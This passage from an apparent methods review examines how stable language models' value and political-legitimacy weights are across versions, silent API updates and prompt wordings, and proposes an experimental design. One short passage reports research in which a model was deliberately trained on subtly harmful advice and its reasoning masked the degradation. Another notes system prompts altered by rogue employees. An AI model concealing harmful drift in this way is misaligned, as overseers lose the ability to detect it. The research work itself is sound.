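The choice of war may matter more. The later version also gave GPT-5 four different reasons for intervening. Domestic support, the attribute most like a mandate, was worth 12.0 points in a humanitarian intervention, 8.3 in the defence of an ally, 0.7 in a great-power rivalry, and −3.4 against an imminent nuclear threat. Its sign changed even though the four sets of weights were similar overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. The 2026 study used only one scenario, so it is unclear whether support lost weight because of the models or because of the war they were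 asked about.

Chupilkin printed his 2025 scenarios in full, so anyone could give them unchanged to current models. That would test drift far better than comparing the papers.

### The same dilemmas in six model families

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) did keep the questions fixed. They wrote ten dilemmas, one for each pair of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with few savings wants a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The model can write it (autonomy) or first talk through the risks (helpfulness). Each model answered every dilemma in 21 wordings, with the options in both orders. The researchers discarded pairs of answers that changed with the order. A value's weight is its share of the choices that remained.

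The table gives four of the GPT versions they tested.

| Version | Safety | Helpfulness | Honesty | Autonomy | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Across successive model versions, the leading value changed from honesty to safety, then to equity, then back to safety. GPT-5.2's profile is much closer to GPT-5's than to that of GPT-5.1, which came between them. Mitic and colleagues put the standard error of a model's averaged profile at 0.035, so differences between wordings can't easily explain the 0.17 rise in equity.

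These weights are coarse, though, because each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas. A weight of 0.39 means that the model chose safety in nearly every dilemma where it appeared, and reversing the choice in one dilemma moves about 0.1 from one value to another. Only one dilemma sets safety against equity, and it concerns a lending system that rejects more applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A reversal there could account for most of safety's temporary fall. The weights therefore depend on which dilemmas are used even more than an AMCE depends on its mixture of profiles.

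Between the oldest and newest versions, autonomy lost weight in five of the six model families and equity gained weight in five. GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek all moved towards safety and equity and away from honesty and autonomy. Grok moved the opposite way on all four values. To test whether this could be chance, Mitic and colleagues shuffled the order of the versions within each family many times and found a trend as strong as the real one in only 1.3% of the shuffles. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because GPT, with six versions, counts for more than the other families. When every family counts equally, the share rises to 18%. They reject counting the families equally, arguing that two of them have only two versions each, which is too few to show a trend.

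They also argue that autonomy declined mainly where little was at stake. In the cases of the resignation letter and a satirical sketch, the share of choices for autonomy fell by an average of 22 percentage points. In the cases of a chemotherapy patient who wants to switch to an alternative treatment and a drone that could carry weapons, it fell by an average of less than one point. But the second average combines large changes in opposite directions, with Gemini falling from 35% to zero and Grok rising from zero to 41%. Without Grok, the pattern is weaker but still holds, with falls of 27 and 9 points.

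The five values are relevant because, like procedure and mandate, they are principles that reasonable people rank differently, and the model's ranking of them did not reliably stay the same after an update. None of them is a legitimacy cue, however, and autonomy here means a user's freedom to decide, not a people's freedom to govern itself.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) offers a smaller comparison that comes closer to measuring a single cue weight. It ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, varying the user's political identity. Grok 3's average stance score was 9.24 with strongly liberal users and 5.05 with moderately liberal ones. Grok 4.3's scores were 4.41 and 5.05, so the effect of the user being strongly rather than moderately liberal went from 4.2 points to −0.6. But both versions declined to take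 a stance in most of their answers, so each average covers only 22 to 44 answers, and the two versions may have taken stances at different points in the conversations.

### Updates that nobody announces

A version name doesn't reliably identify the model a researcher is testing. Programs send prompts to an endpoint, an address where a company runs a model, and the company can replace or adjust that model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, recording the probabilities that each model gave to a single token. Sudden shifts in these probabilities suggested 37 changes on 29 endpoints, but the researchers had no record of actual changes to check them against. Some of the endpoints ran open models, so a published model file doesn't guarantee that a hosting company serves it unaltered.

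Companies make such changes for ordinary reasons, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions safety updates, cost and infrastructure. A company might, for example, switch to a compressed version that is cheaper to run. The paper also describes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on X ran with altered system prompts because of bad updates or rogue employees. Most endpoints don't reveal token probabilities, so the paper offers a cheaper method that needs only the model's output, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. Such changes also create a record-keeping problem for regulators because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model described in a compliance document may not be the one users get.

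In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) found three technical changes that affected chatbots' political judgments. Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces to ask five chatbot set-ups to score 40 actions of recent American presidents from −5 to +5, and to score 15 hypothetical reforms.

- **Mistral** moved the account to a new interface on 27 September 2026. The average score on presidential actions moved towards zero, from 3.20 points away to 2.50, and stayed there. Confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. A user would have seen a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one.
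- **Claude Opus 5** gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in mid-September. Scores of exactly zero, normally 2.5% or less, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev doesn't know the cause, and Opus reported the same knowledge cutoff throughout.
- **Claude Sonnet 5** reported a later knowledge cutoff on six days. On those days it rated the reforms as less beneficial and less contested, while its scores for presidential actions hardly changed.

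If scores moved closer to zero, the cue weights would shrink too, even if their proportions stayed the same. Vasilyev's experiment can't show whether the proportions stayed the same, because real presidential actions differ in many ways at once. Every set-up ranked the four administrations in the same order. Except for Mistral, answers from the same company's chatbot 25 days apart also differed less than same-day answers from different companies' chatbots.

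Other studies suggest that a model that stays stable for a month may still change later. Vasilyev describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often at new releases, along with more hedging. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, although the model's name stayed the same.

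Researchers need to know how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt before they attribute a difference to an update. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude models that received identical prompts two to four weeks apart gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time, whereas a GPT model retested within days did so only 85.6% of the time. A 10% change in answers would therefore be alarming for the Claude models but unremarkable for the GPT model. The paper recommends repeating part of the old experiment before combining data from different dates, which takes little effort and detects most changes that aren't reflected in the version name.

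Reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on mixtures of good and subtly harmful medical advice to produce drift of a known strength. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. This drift was deliberate and the model was small, so it may not resemble what happens in a commercial update, but the result is still a reason to compare versions with reasoning both on and off. Averages can hide changes too. In an earlier trial, an average over seven kinds of behaviour missed changes in two of them, and an average rating can similarly miss a swap between two cue weights.

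### Withdrawn models and revised principles

Once a company withdraws a closed model, its published answers remain, but researchers can't test it with new prompts. Comparing versions often raises questions that the first experimenter didn't foresee. For example, if current models gave less weight to domestic support under Chupilkin's 2025 scenarios, the next step would be to give GPT-4o-mini the 2026 prompt and see whether the difference between the models is the same under both prompts. That is possible only while OpenAI still offers GPT-4o-mini. Researchers who include an open-weight model and run a saved copy, instead of relying on a hosting company, will have at least one model that stays unchanged and available.

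Even if the old model has been saved, researchers may not be able to test a newer one under the same conditions, because the newer model's temperature may be fixed at a different value from the one used in the old experiment.

The weights can also change because a company has changed what it wants the model to value. Suppose Anthropic added control of the territory to the questions about legitimacy in Claude's constitution, and the next Claude gave that cue twice the weight. The old measurement would be out of date, but the model would be doing what Anthropic intended. If training on something unrelated, such as computer code, had doubled the weight by accident, the new measurement would be the same.

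The published experiments can't separate the two. Mitic and colleagues suggest that several companies respond to the same benchmarks, regulators and risks to reputation, but say they can't identify which of these matters. The later version of *The Prompt War*, by Chupilkin, lists three possible sources of the weights: company instructions and training, the text that models learn from, and a kind of rationality that emerges in large models. It leaves the question open. Dated copies of a company's stated principles would help a little. If a weight first shifts in the model version trained on revised principles, and in the direction of the revision, that is some evidence that the company intended the shift.

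## How can a study show that its weights are robust?

Repeating one prompt many times gives a precise weight for that prompt, but it doesn't show what weight another prompt would give. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model scored the same 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would have been however badly the model judged. To show that its weights are robust, a study has to vary the wording, format and role and measure how much the weights change. Existing experiments provide most of what is needed to do this for the four legitimacy cues.

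### A design for the four cues

The experimenter starts by writing down what each cue means when it is present and when it is absent. One possible set of facts is:

| Cue | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional procedure | She took office in the way the constitution requires. | She took office in a way the constitution forbids. |
| Electoral mandate | She won 54% of the vote in an election open to all parties. | She has never stood in a national election. |
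| Territorial control | Her government runs the whole country. | Her government runs no part of the country. |
| Foreign recognition | Brazil, France and India recognise her government. | Brazil, France and India refuse to recognise her government. |

The country should be fictional, but the recognising states should be real and named.

One pass through all sixteen profiles with the same wording, role and country name is a run, and it yields one estimate of each weight. The full design could look like this:

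| Factor | What the study uses | What happens in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | all 16 profiles | gives the four weights |
| Wording | ten versions by ten writers | average, and report the spread |
| Country name | a random draw from a list for each run | average |
| Role | constitutional judge, experienced constitutional judge, diplomat | separate results |
| Answer format | rating from 0 to 100, forced choice | separate results |
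| Order | facts shuffled, options in both orders | average |
| Repeats | ten runs of the ratings, one of the choices | average |
| Model | each dated version | separate results |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as a random sample, because researchers want to generalise beyond the prompts they wrote. It treats temperatures and models as fixed factors, because researchers choose them deliberately. Roles and formats belong with the fixed factors, because averaging a judge's weights with a diplomat's would not be useful. The experienced judge role is a control, and its weights should match the other judge's.

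Forced choices need extra care because two rivals can't both control the whole of one country. If a computer drew each claimant's facts independently, a quarter of the pairs would give both claimants control. If those pairs were dropped, a claimant with control would always face a rival without it, which would inflate the weight of control. Molitor and colleagues warn that a plain regression may not give the AMCE when a design rules out some combinations. The simplest remedy is to put the two claimants in different fictional countries and ask which has the stronger claim to govern her own. This is less realistic, so it helps to add a smaller set of same-country pairs in which exactly one claimant has control.

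Sixteen profiles make 256 ordered pairs, including sixteen in which both claimants have identical profiles. A model that keeps picking the same side in those sixteen must be responding to the position, the letter or the name. Swapping the options also helps slightly more than repeating a call. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's 62.5% of the time when the researchers used some of their calls for swaps, and 60.9% when they used them all for repeats.

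Chupilkin's war experiment is a good template for record-keeping. With each answer, he stored the time, a fingerprint of the prompt, the model he had requested, the model that answered and the company running it. He also stopped the service from switching to another company partway through.

### Do the wordings ask the same question?

Each of the ten writers should work from the list of facts and the question, without seeing the others' versions. A hundred variants generated by a language model from one prompt would probably share its structure. Prompts made by mixing and matching parts have a similar weakness. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used 36 prompt templates made by crossing two sets of six, and warns against analysing them as 36 independent draws.

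Other people should then judge whether the wordings are equivalent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) did this for prompts that ask a model to evaluate text. Three annotators rated whether each pair of prompts set the same task, with an average rating of 76 out of 100. Text-similarity software is a poor substitute, since prompts it scored as closer in meaning did not produce more consistent verdicts.

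Even approved wordings can give different results. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 when models received the same prompt again, and averaged 0.4 or lower when they received different approved wordings. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so most of the instability came from the models.

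One faulty wording can also make a stable model look unstable. Messing tested five prompts on a multiple-choice exam, and one left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers exceeded the length limit. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

The experimenter also needs to know whether the model read each cue as intended. In separate conversations, she can show it the same descriptions and ask only factual questions, such as whether the claimant took office lawfully and who runs the country. Changing the sentence for one cue should change the answer about that fact but not the answers about the other three.

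It helps to ask the model about something the description leaves open, such as whether the election was fair. Tinoco held his election after seizing power, and a model that reads about an unlawful takeover may reasonably doubt the vote that followed. Part of the weight measured for procedure would then come from the model's lower opinion of the mandate. Adding that local observers found the count accurate would reduce this effect. The experimenter should make such changes before seeing any weights, so that she can't drop a wording because its result is inconvenient.

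### Why wordings matter more than repeats

Suppose the weight of procedure varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points, and between runs of the same wording with one of 10. With $W$ wordings and $R$ runs of each, the standard error of the average weight is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between wordings and $\sigma_r$ the one between runs. Extra runs shrink only the second term. One wording with 100 runs gives $\sqrt{64 + 1} \approx 8.1$ points, while ten wordings with ten runs each give $\sqrt{6.4 + 1} \approx 2.7$. Both designs take 1,600 calls. The last column of the table shows what happens if wording hardly matters.

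| Wordings | Runs of each | SE if wordings vary by 8 points | SE if wordings vary by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A study with one wording measures only the variation between runs, so it would report a standard error of 1 point instead of 8.1. Its 95% interval would contain the average weight over wordings only about 19% of the time. Messing found a milder version of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one prompt and one judge were right only 78% of the time. Adding more comparisons made this worse because it narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

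The formula assumes that the wordings express the same question and are drawn independently from the population of wordings that interests the experimenter. It also assumes that runs are independent, that every wording has the same number of runs, and that answers are equally noisy under each wording. The model, role and format stay fixed. Any other sampled factor, such as the country, adds its own term to the formula.

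How much the extra wordings help depends on $\sigma_w$, which nobody has measured for political legitimacy. The hotel audit suggests a value near 1 for plain facts, where wordings and repeats are almost interchangeable. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of judging model accounted for 44%. By contrast, *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave models 2,365 science questions under 32 prompt set-ups that varied the wording, option order and number of examples. With a single set-up, the reliability of the estimates of question difficulty was at most 0.65. Averaging all 32 raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance.

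Changing the format can matter even more. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI, such as shutdown, using five question formats with five repeats of each. The reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348. Hung projects that doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, and doubling the formats to 0.516. Some formats required a choice and others a threshold or an exchange rate, so these figures probably overstate the effect of rewording alone. They also cover only five of the models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

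Each wording still needs repeated runs. With one run per wording, the experimenter can't tell a real difference between wordings from chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares confusing the two to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology. Repeats also help to identify an odd wording, but with ten runs each, the difference between two wordings has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

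Ten wordings is also a small sample. In the example, the 95% interval for the average weight extends 6.2 points either side of the estimate, and an observed spread of 8.6 points between the wordings' weights is compatible with a true spread of about 6 to 16 points. Didenko and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that standard corrections for clustered data need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. The writers of the wordings may also share habits that their readers don't notice, especially if they all work in English at one university.

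### Which weights change with the wording?

When a cue's weight changes with the wording, the cue and the wording interact. The following regression estimates these interactions for the ratings:

$$Y = \mu + u_w + \sum_{j=1}^{4} (\beta_j + b_{jw})\,A_j + e$$

$Y$ is the rating, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $A_j$ is +½ when cue $j$ is present and −½ when it is absent. $\beta_j$ is the cue's average weight, and $b_{jw}$ is the amount that wording $w$ adds to or subtracts from that weight. $u_w$ is the amount that wording $w$ raises or lowers every rating, which separates level effects from changes in the weights. $e$ is the remaining random variation. If the cues interact, the experimenter can include their products in the model, and with this coding the $\beta_j$ are still AMCEs.

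The usual approach is a hierarchical model, which treats the $b_{jw}$ as random draws and estimates their standard deviation for each cue. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides code for such a model. A simpler alternative is to estimate the four weights separately under each wording and average them.

Political scientists developed similar methods for a related problem. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, point out that researchers often test a general theory on a single topic, although another topic might give a different result. Clifford and Rainey (2023), in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, recommend reporting the effect for each topic, the standard deviation of those effects and perhaps whether some feature of the topics predicts the differences. In a study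 of prompt wording, the feature could be whether the prompt says "rightful" or "legitimate".

Even if all the wordings were equivalent, the estimated weights would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points for ten runs per wording. To account for chance variation, Hung simulated data in which format had no effect. Format still appeared to account for 28% of the differences between models' preferences on average, compared with 88% in the real data. A study of the four cues could simulate ratings from one fixed set of weights and count how often the estimated weights vary as much across wordings as they do in the real data.

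### Comparing ratings with choices

To put rating weights and choice weights on a common scale, the experimenter can divide the absolute value of each weight by the sum of all four absolute values. Rating weights of 30, 20, 10 and 5 then become shares of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%. If the model always chose the claimant with the higher total under those weights, its forced-choice shares would be 48%, 29%, 16% and 8%. Because the shares differ even when the model is consistent, the experimenter should predict the choice shares from the model's ratings and treat only a departure from that prediction as an effect of format.

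Shares, like standardised scores, don't show how strongly a model responds, so the results should also include the raw weights. In Hung's study, standardising the scores within each model and format removed any overall difference between models.

Missing answers can also distort the comparison. In Hung's data, 92% of answers were usable in the format that graded intensity in words, but only 72% in the exchange-rate format. If a model rates certain claimants but doesn't choose between them, the two sets of weights describe different cases.

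### Reporting sign, ranking, ratio and size

A study can estimate a weight's average precisely even when the weight varies widely between wordings. Suppose four weights average 30, 20, 10 and 5 points across wordings, and each varies independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points. The four tests of stability then give very different results.

| Test | What to report | Result in the example |
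|---|---|---|
| Sign | share of wordings in which a cue's weight is negative | recognition 27%, control 11%, mandate and procedure under 1% |
| Ranking | share of wordings in which two cues swap places | procedure and mandate 19%, control and recognition 33% |
| Ratio | the ratio of two average weights, with an interval | procedure to mandate 1.5, from about 1 to 2 |
| Size | share of wordings within a margin chosen in advance | within 5 points of the average: 47% |

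More data would narrow the interval for the ratio but barely change the other results. Even if the experimenter knew for certain that recognition added 5 points on average, more than a quarter of wordings would still give it a negative weight.

To claim that a weight is the same size under two wordings, the experimenter has to show that the whole interval for the difference lies within the margin. A difference that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small study may fail to detect a change.

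### When to stop, and what to decide beforehand

An experimenter who checks the results as they arrive may be tempted to stop as soon as a weight becomes significant. Molitor and colleagues simulated experiments in which no attribute had any effect, checking the results after every ten respondents. An ordinary significance test gave at least one false positive in about 35% of the experiments, instead of the intended 5%.

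Anytime-valid inference widens the confidence intervals so that the error rate holds however often the researcher checks the results. She can then stop collecting data when an effect is distinguishable from zero, when its interval is narrow enough, or when both are true. The first rule is enough for a claim about the effect's sign, but claims about ratios or sizes need narrow intervals. She must choose the method's tuning value before her first check.

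The guarantee depends on having many independent units, which are people in a survey and wordings in an average over wordings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers as independent participants makes a sample look larger than it is. In GYROval, the benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, treating 30 nearly identical runs of 225 items as 6,750 independent observations would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

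With only ten wordings, Molitor and colleagues' formula gives an interval about 1.7 times as wide as an ordinary one, and the guarantee is only approximate. Fixing the number of wordings and runs in advance and looking at the weights only at the end is simpler. Anytime-valid inference would be more useful with a large pool of wordings, such as questions from real users. If money may run out, the experimenter can copy Hung, who completed each round of repeats before starting the next, so that stopping early would have meant losing whole rounds instead of leaving scattered gaps.

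Preregistration means publishing the study's plan before collecting the data. It is especially valuable here because trying another prompt takes almost no effort. In the running example, a researcher who tried ten wordings and reported only the one that gave procedure the most weight would overstate that weight by about 13 points on average. The plan should contain the wordings, the expected differences between roles, the margin for counting results as the "same size" and the rules for handling refusals. Hung saved the rules in the study's own repository before the run but acknowledges that this is weaker than a public registration. Chupilkin fixed the design of his war experiment in advance but did not preregister it.

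### Does crossing everything cost too much?

The design above requires 4,800 ratings and 7,680 choices, or 12,480 calls per model. That is manageable for one model, since Hung made 11,528 calls in 102 minutes. Twenty models would require about 250,000 calls, which could be expensive if the models reason at length, and each extra language would add another 250,000.

Much of this precision is unnecessary. Ten wordings with two runs each give a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 2.7 for ten runs each, and need only a fifth as many runs. Messing found similarly diminishing returns on the safety benchmark. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while a full design with eight repeats cost 120 times as much and cut it by only a further 5%. Most of the first gain probably came from averaging over judges. A study of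 cue weights can't average over judges, because the judge is the model being measured.

Messing advises running a small pilot first to see where the variation comes from. For the ratings, five wordings with three runs each would take 240 calls. If the two judges' weights match in a further pilot, the experimenter can drop one judge. She can then run the full design on one or two models and a reduced version on the others.

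### Does the average describe any real use?

Each user sends one prompt, so an average over ten wordings may not match what any user sees. This is a good reason to report the spread as well as the average. If the weight on procedure averages 30 points with a standard deviation of 8 across wordings, someone who writes a new prompt should expect a weight between about 14 and 46. The average is still fairer for comparing two models, because a single wording might favour one of them.

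A company that sends every case through the same prompt doesn't need the average over wordings. It should use all its runs to test that prompt repeatedly, with its own system prompt and settings. With 100 runs, the standard error is then 1 point, because the company isn't generalising to other wordings.

A harder problem is that nobody has a list of all possible prompts to sample from. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models play a game in which each could attack or do nothing, and checked that his results held in each of four models. He rightly argues that identical effect sizes under every possible prompt would not be a meaningful standard, but an experimenter can still measure how much the sizes vary. She has to say whose prompts she sampled, because ten wordings by constitutional lawyers only support a claim about how lawyers would ask, and soldiers or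 journalists may ask differently.
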